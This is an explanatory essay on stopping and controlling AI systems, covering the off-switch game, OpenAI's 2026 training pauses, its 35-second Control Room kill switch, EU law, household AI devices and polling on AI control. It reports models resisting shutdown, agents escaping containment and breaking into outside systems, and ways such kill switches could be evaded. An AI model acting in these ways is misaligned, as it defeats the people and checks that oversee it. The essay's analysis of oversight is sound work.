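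Research and law are both slow. In 2015, Soares and colleagues called the shutdown button a "simple problem" but left it "wide-open". Nine years later, Thornley went through the conditions of his own theorems, looking for one that a useful agent could safely break. On a first look, he found none that clearly worked. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the main duties for high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

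The third reason applies to technology in general. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody was in a position to regulate exhaust fumes or suburbs, and by the time people understood those problems, they had built cities around the car.

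AI fits this pattern in some respects. A company that has replaced its support staff with agents can't easily switch the agents off, because the people who knew the work have left. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch is always worth 0 to the person. If a business depends on the machine, pressing it might be worth −50, and then she hesitates even when she thinks the plan is bad and the machine has done nothing to resist.

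### Objections, and how they have aged

People who began work on AI shutdown in 2015 weren't early by much. That year the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem was too far off to work on productively. Eleven years later, OpenAI paused its training runs because its own agents, though not superintelligent, had broken into another company's systems. Ng was right that "evil" is the wrong word, but the problem was closer than he suggested.

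Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were replying to people who said that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Later evidence has undermined that claim. Nobody is known to have programmed o3 or Grok 4 to preserve themselves, yet both got around a shutdown to finish some maths problems. A weaker version of the claim still holds, since clear instructions removed most of the resistance.

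The objection that early rules lock in decisions before the facts are known has held up much better. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Lawmakers also had to add rules for general-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT, while negotiating the AI Act, because the 2021 proposal had none.

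Early control measures may not fit the systems that eventually arrive. Soares and colleagues analysed a machine whose makers write down its utility function, so they could in principle set the reward for shutdown to exactly 100. Developers don't write down a language model's goals, so penalty terms and carefully balanced rewards don't carry over directly. Keeping the machine uncertain, as the off-switch game recommends, is also hard when nobody can reliably inspect its uncertainty. The early work has been more useful for identifying ways that control can fail. For instance, Biyani and colleagues looked for agents that can't be stopped and agents that stop too easily, the same two failures that Soares and colleagues had found in their equations.

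Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer choices that people can easily reverse. This favours early measures that don't require anyone to guess correctly what will go wrong. A rule banning a particular training method may be obsolete in two years, but the ability to halt a system, a signature that shows who gave the order, and staff who could do the work without the machine are useful in many different futures.

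### Three layers of off switch

Asking a machine to stop works only if it cooperates. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should shift outside it, to gates and permissions that limit in advance what a system can do and to controls that work without its cooperation. People can put such controls at three layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | How they can stop a system | What escapes |
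|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers and the governments that license exports | Refuse to sell the chips, or build chips that need a renewed licence to run | Chips already sold without such a lock |
| Data centre | The company that runs the computers | End the job or cut the power | A copy running somewhere else |
| Model access | The company that serves the model | Refuse further requests to the model | A stolen copy, or a model that anyone can download |

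Controls on chips are the slowest. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These restrictions affect who can build powerful systems, but they can't halt one that is already misbehaving. Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed could do that, and several researchers have proposed them.

The other two layers work faster but depend on knowing where every copy is. METR found that eleven companies' policies include security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model beyond the reach of its maker's switch. Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Qwen 3.8 27B, the least compliant model in the October test, is one of these, so its maker can't switch off the copies that people have downloaded. (Switching off AI inside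 household devices raises separate problems.)

### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

OpenAI tried several of these measures in quick succession in 2026. In July, agents in one of its internal hacking tests got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to pause the run. An agent could therefore continue for up to about an hour after the tools detected a problem.

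Some of this monitoring involves reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune notes that this reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what a model is doing. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

Axios reports that when OpenAI announced the first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented behaviour that would require one. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own.

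On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used its access to contact an outside chatbot, and that a monitoring model caught it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Insider, it resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

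In November, OpenAI introduced *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if a monitor or a member of staff has ended the job. The delay comes from storing recent permissions briefly, because checking every request afresh would be too slow. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

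The switch sits outside both the model and the research job, whose code changes often and might contain mistakes. A halted job may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request. This design gives a machine much less reason to disable the switch, since doing so would also stop its own output. In the terms of the off-switch game, OpenAI has tried to remove the option of acting without permission, so it matters less whether the machine would have chosen to wait.

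A model could still get around the switch by running outside Control Room, which OpenAI continually checks for. Thirty-five seconds is also long enough for an agent to send a message or delete a file. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the clock starts only when a person or monitoring program orders the stop. OpenAI has published no independent tests and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false. The person in the off-switch game sees the plan before deciding, but at OpenAI the harder part may be noticing that there is a decision to make.

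### Safety cases and legal duties

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed, and other dangerous industries already use them. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to proceed, which is useful when nobody knows exactly what a new system will do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

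The company that wants to run the job also approves the argument, so outside checks matter. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding based on conversations with staff, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, but it can't publish the finding unless it establishes it independently.

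These are company rules, and a company can change them. The EU's AI Act is the main law that would require human control, while several proposals in the US Congress have yet to pass. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them properly, which includes overruling a result and safely halting the system with a stop button or similar control. Overseers are also meant to understand the system's limits and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. In the off-switch game, being able to overrule and halt the system keeps the switch within reach, while understanding its limits and guarding against too much trust should lower e.

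Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. EU data protection law already lets people ask for human review of some fully automated decisions. But a bank that buys a lending system before December 2027 will get a stop button only if the maker chooses to include one or the bank insists on it.

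## What changes when AI is built into everyday devices?

The stop button that the AI Act requires depends on someone watching the system and knowing what it is. Omnipresent AI, meaning AI built into ordinary objects and services, often has no such overseer. People encounter it without choosing to open it, as with a thermostat that works out its own schedule or AI text above search results. The people it affects may not have bought or set up the device or service, and may not know that it contains AI.

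### The case for AI in the background

*The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) described a future in which computers would be so common that nobody noticed them. Mark Weiser, who worked at PARC, Xerox's research laboratory in California, compared them to electric motors. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. Once motors became small and cheap, manufacturers put them everywhere. Weiser noted that the manual for a typical car listed 22 motors, which drivers use without thinking about them. He wanted hundreds of computers in every room, and he expected people to notice them about as often as they notice the wiring in the walls.

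Weiser's main concern was attention. He thought desktop computers made people sit in front of a box and learn its jargon, while a walk in the woods was relaxing even though it offered more information than any computer. He imagined a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock detects that she is about to wake and asks if she wants coffee. She mumbles "yes", one of the two words the clock understands. On the way to work, a display in her car shows a traffic jam ahead and a new food shop nearby, and she decides to take the next exit. Nearly everything in Sal's day either waits for her answer or gives her information and leaves the choice to her. Weiser thought none of it would need a revolution in AI.

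Sam Altman wants an assistant that does more without being prompted. The Romanian news channel Antena 3 reported an interview, published on 21 October 2026, in which he argued that phones and laptops are wonderful inventions but were designed for people to use, not AI. Much of his life happens away from a computer, and his assistant can't easily follow a conversation in a room. He could leave his phone on the table to record, but that would be awkward because nobody could be sure it was still recording once the screen went dark. The assistant also wouldn't know if someone else had walked in and it should now keep a secret. He thinks AI that reduces mental effort, acts on its own initiative and understands the whole situation would benefit from new hardware. In an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2025), he described a device with "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" that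 would learn when to filter things out and when to ask.

Altman has also complained that current devices work only when people actively use them, according to Business Today (2026). But that limitation gives people a simple form of control, since anyone can stop such a device by leaving it alone. A device that acts on its own initiative needs another way for people to stop it.

Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone, explains OpenAI's plans differently. In *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026), he says OpenAI has to build its own microphones, cameras and location sensors because Apple's privacy rules keep it from getting the information they collect through the iPhone. Both explanations may be true, since Altman also wants this information. But if Fadell is right, the new device is partly meant to get around a limit that protects iPhone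 owners.

The benefits could be largest for people who find ordinary devices hard to use. A man who can't get out of bed unaided can turn on a light by asking a speaker, and a blind woman can photograph a letter and have an AI app read it to her. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes ElliQ, a device for older adults that looks like a desk lamp. It starts conversations several times a day with jokes or questions, keeps track of appointments and helps monitor heart rate and blood pressure. Unprompted reminders are useful to people who forget appointments because they don't have to remember to ask for them.

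Other people gain less each time, but the gains add up. Someone who saves ten seconds on each of twenty small tasks a day gets back about 20 hours a year.

### How far it has gone

For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. They found that 35% had a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell with AI features, 13% a robot vacuum with AI features and 11% a thermostat with AI features. For the last three, they asked people first whether they had the device and then whether it used AI, which owners may not know.

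Search engines have brought AI to many more people than household devices have. In the same survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries that appear unrequested at the top of search results, while 49% said they used chatbots, which they have to open. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read a summary, so they can hardly have made a decision about it.

Reading AI summaries is clear evidence that people accept AI in the sense of using it, but not that they endorse it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expect their information to become more secure. Since 60% of adults read AI summaries, and 60% and 71% add up to 131%, at least 31% must both read the summaries and expect AI to make their information less secure.

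### OpenAI's planned device

OpenAI bought the design studio of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, for $6.5 billion in 2025. By late November 2026 the public still didn't know what their first device would look like. *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* (The Straits Times) and *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) relay most of the known details. Many of these come from the news agency Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the project.

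| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era" | OpenAI, in a court filing in October 2026 |
| The first product is a speaker without a screen, shaped like a doughnut and priced at more than $300 | Bloomberg's reports |
| It has a camera and other sensors, learns from personal information such as the owner's emails, and can control appliances | Bloomberg's reports |
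| It has moving parts that make it seem alive, and a battery so that people can carry it between rooms | Bloomberg's reports |
| OpenAI will show it in 2026 and sell it from 2027 | Bloomberg's reports; an OpenAI executive said in January that late 2026 was the "most likely" time for a debut |

OpenAI executive Chris Lehane would not commit to a sale date for the company's first device, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), described a broader aim in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, listing "AI-native devices" alongside data centres, chips and models as parts of one system in which each part strengthens the others.

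Apple's lawsuit could still delay the product. Apple accuses OpenAI of using trade secrets that former Apple employees took with them, which OpenAI denies. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use any such secrets while the case continues.

### Where the model runs

A smart speaker usually does very little of the processing itself. A small program on the device listens for a wake word, such as the assistant's name, and when it detects the word, the device sends the recording to the company's servers, where a large model generates an answer. Fadell expects OpenAI's device to work similarly. He describes it as a screenless smartphone that would send its sensor data through the owner's phone to AI agents in the cloud, or perhaps to an app on the phone.

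He also expects OpenAI to move simple tasks onto people's own devices eventually. Altman has argued for keeping the work in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* quotes him as saying that memory chips are scarce and that a home computer uses its own only 5% of the time. The same chips would do twelve times as much work in a data centre that kept them busy 60% of the time. The article notes that Altman is also defending OpenAI's business model, and that computer enthusiasts fear they will only be able to rent.

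Running AI in the cloud is more efficient, but where it runs also determines who can stop it. If an assistant runs on a company's servers, the company can halt or change it for everybody at once, which is one of the layers of off switch described earlier. The owner of a speaker can stop it listening by unplugging it. But if she has also given the assistant permission to answer her messages, it could keep doing so, because the company's servers write the replies. To stop it completely, she would have to withdraw the permission in her account settings or close the account.

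A downloaded model works the other way round. A family that has the file on its own computer can delete it at any time, but the maker can't reach it.

| Question | Assistant on a company's servers | Model that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop one household's copy? | The household, by closing its account, or the company | Whoever has the computer |
| Who can stop every copy? | The company | Nobody |
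| What if the maker finds a dangerous fault? | It can correct the model for everyone the same day | It can publish a corrected version, which people may ignore |
| What if the maker closes down? | The assistant probably stops working | The model keeps working |
| What if the internet connection fails? | Most functions stop | The model keeps working |
| Who receives what the device hears? | The company | Nobody, unless another program sends it on |

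Developers can't recall an open AI model the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, because nobody keeps a register of who has copied it, and a copy takes minutes to make. In an interview on the investment firm Insight Partners' website, Fadell worries that anyone can get a small open model that runs on a phone, and he sees no "regulatory way of stopping it". He is right about the copies that already exist, but regulators could still set rules for the phones, app stores and appliances through which most people would get such models. Those rules would do little to stop a determined criminal.

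Letting companies switch off their AI models may be best for the public but not for every household. Everyone is safer if a company can switch off a model that turns out to help people make weapons. But a family that relies on an assistant to remind a grandfather about his pills may prefer one that no company can withdraw.

Many products run AI locally but let the maker change it remotely. A doorbell might recognise faces on its own chip, with no recording leaving the house, while its maker can still replace the software overnight. The owner gets the privacy of a local model without the control. Buyers therefore need to know who can change the model as well as where it runs.

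### Visitors who never agreed

The person who sets up a speaker agrees to its terms, but her children, the babysitter and the plumber don't, and few of them would think to ask. In September, Altman himself said he finds it "very uncomfortable" to talk to people wearing camera glasses, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says camera-equipped smart glasses make him ‘very uncomfortable’*. Yet if Bloomberg is right, his company's speaker will have a camera too. A camera on a shelf is less intrusive than one pointing at your face during a conversation, but it is easier to miss.

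His example of the secret shows how hard it is to protect visitors. To stop talking when somebody else comes in, the assistant must detect that person. It probably has to identify them too, because the owner's husband may already know the secret while the neighbour doesn't. The assistant would then be watching the neighbour to protect the owner. In the formula for the five stances, it could put a high weight on the owner's interests and none on the neighbour's.

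Weiser warned early on that hundreds of linked computers in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and that a single rogue device might record everything that happened around it. He liked a rule from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University, that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world and no more. A burglar can break through a locked door, but he leaves evidence. Likewise, someone who wants to record a dinner party should have to do something that the guests can see or later discover.

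A shutter over the camera meets Morris's standard, as does a mute button with a light that everyone in the room can see. A setting in an app on the host's phone doesn't, because guests can't check it. Even a good mute button only helps visitors who know what the device is and feel able to ask their host to press it, and a cleaner who needs the job may not feel able to ask.

### What stops working when it is off

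Weiser wrote that in a room full of computers "you'll never be able to shut off everything in the room at once". He meant this as a problem for programmers, because operating systems then expected people to shut a machine down before adding hardware. It is now also a problem for people who want to be able to switch off the AI in their devices.

Devices that depend on a company's online service can stop working when the company turns it off. Nest, the thermostat maker that Fadell founded, bought Revolv, whose $300 hub let people control their lights and locks from a phone. In 2016 Nest closed the service, and the hubs stopped working. Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant released in 2024, lost nearly all its functions in February 2025, after HP bought most of the company. A service can also stop by accident. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, some owners of internet-connected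 mattress covers couldn't change the temperature of their beds.

Owners face the same difficulty when they want to switch something off themselves. Suppose an assistant runs the door lock and gives medicine reminders, and its owner, Ana, objects only to its microphone. Getting rid of the microphone is worth 5 units to her, but if she has to unplug the whole device to do it, she loses the lock and the reminders, which are worth 8. She therefore leaves it on and appears in the company's figures as a satisfied user. If the microphone had its own switch, she would turn it off and lose only spoken commands, which are worth 1 to her.

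A maker can avoid putting Ana in this position by giving each function a simple fallback, such as a key for the lock and a dial for the heating. These are much cheaper to include during design than to add after installation.

### An energy manager that overrides the thermostat

A household system could treat a resident as an inconvenience even if nobody intended it to and the system wasn't very intelligent. For example, an energy manager might control the heating on a cold evening when electricity is expensive. The made-up numbers below give the evening's heating bill and the residents' discomfort, both in dollars.

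| Temperature | Heating bill | Discomfort to Ana, who is healthy | Discomfort to her frail mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 °C | 2.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 17 °C | 1.80 | 1.60 | 8.00 |

If the manager considers only the bill, it chooses 17 °C whoever is at home. If it gives the resident's discomfort full weight (w = 1), it chooses 19 °C when Ana is alone (a total of 2.80) and 21 °C when her mother is alone (a total of 3.00). A manager that cares about residents but assumes they are all as healthy as Ana would leave her mother at 19 °C, which would save 60 cents but cause her $2 of discomfort. This is a small version of the mistake Soares expects from a superintelligence, which might care about people but measure the wrong harm.

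Ana's mother can turn up the dial, and a few ordinary settings determine how the manager responds. It could treat her action as evidence that she is colder than it assumed, and adjust its plans for the rest of the winter. The machine in the off-switch game uses a person's decision in this way. Or it could treat her action as a departure from the schedule and return the temperature to 17 °C an hour later, which would be treating her as an inconvenience even though nothing in the program represents her.

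Companies may drift towards the second design. If a maker advertises the product by how much money it saves, its figures get worse each time a user turns the dial. Engineers could improve the figures by shortening the time before the schedule resumes, or by moving the manual control three menus deep. In a rented flat, the manager may also serve the landlord who pays the bill.

During a heat wave in Colorado in August 2022, the power company Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for several hours. Some said their homes reached 88 °F (31 °C). The customers had joined a scheme that paid them $100 to sign up and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their air conditioning, but previously they had been able to override the adjustments. Xcel had a decent defence, since the customers had agreed to take part and it was trying to avoid power cuts that would have left many more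 people without cooling. But a child or lodger in one of those homes had not agreed to anything, and a remote switch can't detect whether anyone inside is ill. The episode involved no advanced AI. A better system might have spared the homes where the heat was dangerous, but it would have needed data on who was at home and how healthy they were.

### Turning the AI off

Some products let people turn AI features off. The iPhone's settings include a switch for Apple's AI features, and in February 2026 Mozilla added a single control to its Firefox browser that blocks current and future AI features. With a control like Mozilla's, people don't have to look for a new setting after every update.

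Default settings probably matter more, because most people never change them. In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes pictures of the user's screen so that AI can search them later. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default, but made it opt-in after security researchers objected. Apple did the opposite in January 2025, when an update began turning on its AI features automatically on phones that could run them.

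Companies rarely publish figures on how many people use these controls. Amazon gave one in March 2025, when it withdrew an option that let some Echo speakers process spoken requests without sending the recordings to its servers. It said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the option. This may not mean that few people mind sending their voice to Amazon. Only a few Echo models offered the option, and only in the United States, so if Amazon was counting all its Echo customers, most of them could never have used it. Others may not have known about it.

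The figure also seems at odds with surveys in which 71% of Americans expect AI to make their data less secure and many people say they want more personal control over AI. People may care less in practice than they say in surveys, or they may care but not look through the menus. A company could test this by offering some customers the choice when they first plug in the speaker, and comparing their answers with those of customers who have to look for it.

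Amazon withdrew the option because it was adding more powerful AI features that rely on its servers. Customers who had used it could start sending their recordings to Amazon or stop giving the speaker spoken commands.

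## What control measures do people want, and have they got them?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want control over AI. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI and campaigns for regulating it, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. It also reports that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

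Neither statement mentioned a drawback. In most of its other questions, the institute had voters choose between two policies. In one question, 78% preferred requiring companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control, while 8% preferred having no regulation and holding users responsible for anything illegal. When the alternative was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, voters still preferred the safeguards, by 66% to 21%.

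A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September had similar results. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worry that AI models will harm people on their own initiative, and even more worry that people will use them to harm others. They want to slow AI down, but very few want to stop it, partly because they think the United States must develop AI faster than China. It would be hard for the United States to slow down and stay ahead unless China slowed down too or the American lead was long enough to give some of it up.

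Four other organisations have asked related questions. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) covers two rounds of interviews with mostly the same people. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) is a telephone poll. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, analyses a slightly older survey. The table also includes the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues.

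| Poll | American adults asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | A national sample | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The same people | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
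| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 | How important is it, out of 10, that a responsible body oversees the most capable AI? | 78% gave 6 or more, 48% gave 10 |

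Pew found that 63% of people thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC's question about speed produced a similar figure, 64%. But Pew's total includes people who weren't sure, while AP-NORC's can include very few. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 63 out of 84, or 75%, gave that answer. The similar headline figures therefore don't show that opinion stayed the same between February and October.

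### How firm is the support?

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. It probably inflates the 86%, but it can't account for most of it. If 20% of the sample would have agreed with anything, 83% of the rest (66 of every 80) still wanted the off switch. If 40% would have, the figure is 77%.

A more serious weakness is that the question presents only the benefit. Few people would object to a "guaranteed" off switch if nobody mentions its drawbacks, who would hold it, or that engineers don't know how to guarantee one for a model that somebody has copied. In the AI Policy Institute poll, the three agree-or-disagree statements about control drew 82% to 86% support, while support for oversight in the other formats ran from 59% to 78%. Those questions were also about different policies, so the format may explain only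 part of the gap. Naming an alternative didn't reduce support for a formal safety review before release, which 65% favoured when asked about it alone and 68% chose over a lighter approach.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin cites a poll which found that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But slower development is a mild drawback for people who already think AI is moving too fast. A harder question would be whether the government should be able to shut down an AI system that hospitals and banks rely on.

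Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The same ban lost to required safeguards by 66% to 21% but beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, which is almost the same policy as the ban. Campaigners can therefore quote about 65% for a pause and their opponents can quote 21%, and both figures are accurate. Many people seem to want somebody to take charge, and will back a pause if they aren't offered an option they prefer.

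Public caution about AI doesn't seem to come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, and 79% of the highest scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. This group may include people who work in the industry or overestimate what they know.

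The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join, and wrote the questions itself. In 2023 it had the polling company YouGov ask some of the same questions, word for word, of YouGov's own respondents, and says the results were close. That is a fair check on the panel, but it can't reveal faults in the wording.

People can also want control over AI without putting it ahead of jobs and the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that when voters have to choose, more of them worry about AI disrupting the economy than about AI escaping human control. The AP-NORC poll found that people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

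### Do people outside the United States agree?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Because they varied these features independently, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

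People modestly prefer rules that put safety first when the alternative is another kind of regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where both proposals regulated AI in some way, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, or roughly 56% against 44%. That is about four times the effect of the other two features. The gap was much wider, at 78% against 8%, when the AI Policy Institute offered no regulation as the alternative.

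The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weakest in India and China. The Chinese result was too small to distinguish confidently from no preference. Yet Chinese respondents were among the keenest on regulating AI, and they preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes China and the US will slow down together, although the experiment tested views on general principles, not on a treaty.

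### Are young people more worried or less?

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Some other pollsters found that young people were more pessimistic, and others found that age made little difference.

| Poll | Measure | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65+) |
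| Gottfried and colleagues | Expect a bad effect on society over 20 years | 48% (18–29) | 37% (50+) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Expect a bad effect on the US over 10 years | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65+) |
| Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% (born 1997–2008) | 72% (born 1928–1945) |

Part of the explanation is that the questions measure different things. Young people can enjoy using AI and still expect it to take their jobs. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and in Quinnipiac's poll 81% of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest. The AI Policy Institute asked people to weigh their excitement against their concern, so young people's excitement about AI lowers their score. Pew and Annenberg asked people to predict AI's effects, and young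 people's predictions were pessimistic.

That can't be the full explanation, because pollsters also disagree when they ask about speed. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. But in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use is moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, against 18% of older adults.

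Who was interviewed probably matters here. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute interviewed voters, and the young people who vote are not typical of their generation. YouGov interviewed adults in general, but both it and the AI Policy Institute's supplier recruit from panels that people volunteer to join. Some people on volunteer panels click through at random for the reward, and they are more likely than other respondents to claim to be young. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12% of the under-30s in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers like these would obscure what young people think. Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg choose their panel members at random, so their results for young adults deserve more weight. Putting the AI Policy Institute's question to one of those panels could settle the matter fairly cheaply.

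Younger and older people differ less on AI policy than in how they feel about AI. Annenberg found that 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Even in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters under 35 wanted the off switch. Support is also similar across parties, with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans in favour.

### Who should hold the switch?

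Someone has to press an off switch, and most Americans doubt the likely candidates, the government and AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. At least a quarter of adults therefore lack confidence in both.

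Confidence also depends on who is in office. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on this point. By 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Respondents to the off-switch question weren't told who would control the switch. If they had been told it was the president, Republicans and Democrats might have given very different answers.

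When pollsters do name somebody, no single institution wins. Sargent and colleagues asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The options included the US government, private companies, a public-private partnership and a partnership of several countries. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Taken literally, this means these people would trust nobody on the list, though Sargent and colleagues read it as having no opinion. More than half of those who did choose somebody chose one of the two partnerships.

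In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry was the most popular single option, but the three government options add up to 61%. That is close to the 62% who preferred government-led safety standards when the AI Policy Institute offered a straight choice between those and company-led standards, which 24% chose. Most people want public authorities to oversee AI, but they disagree about which one.

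Many people don't expect anyone to impose such controls. About half of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought companies would develop AI as capable as human experts with minimal safeguards. In June, CBS News found that majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and in October about 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the pollsters, mentioned *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

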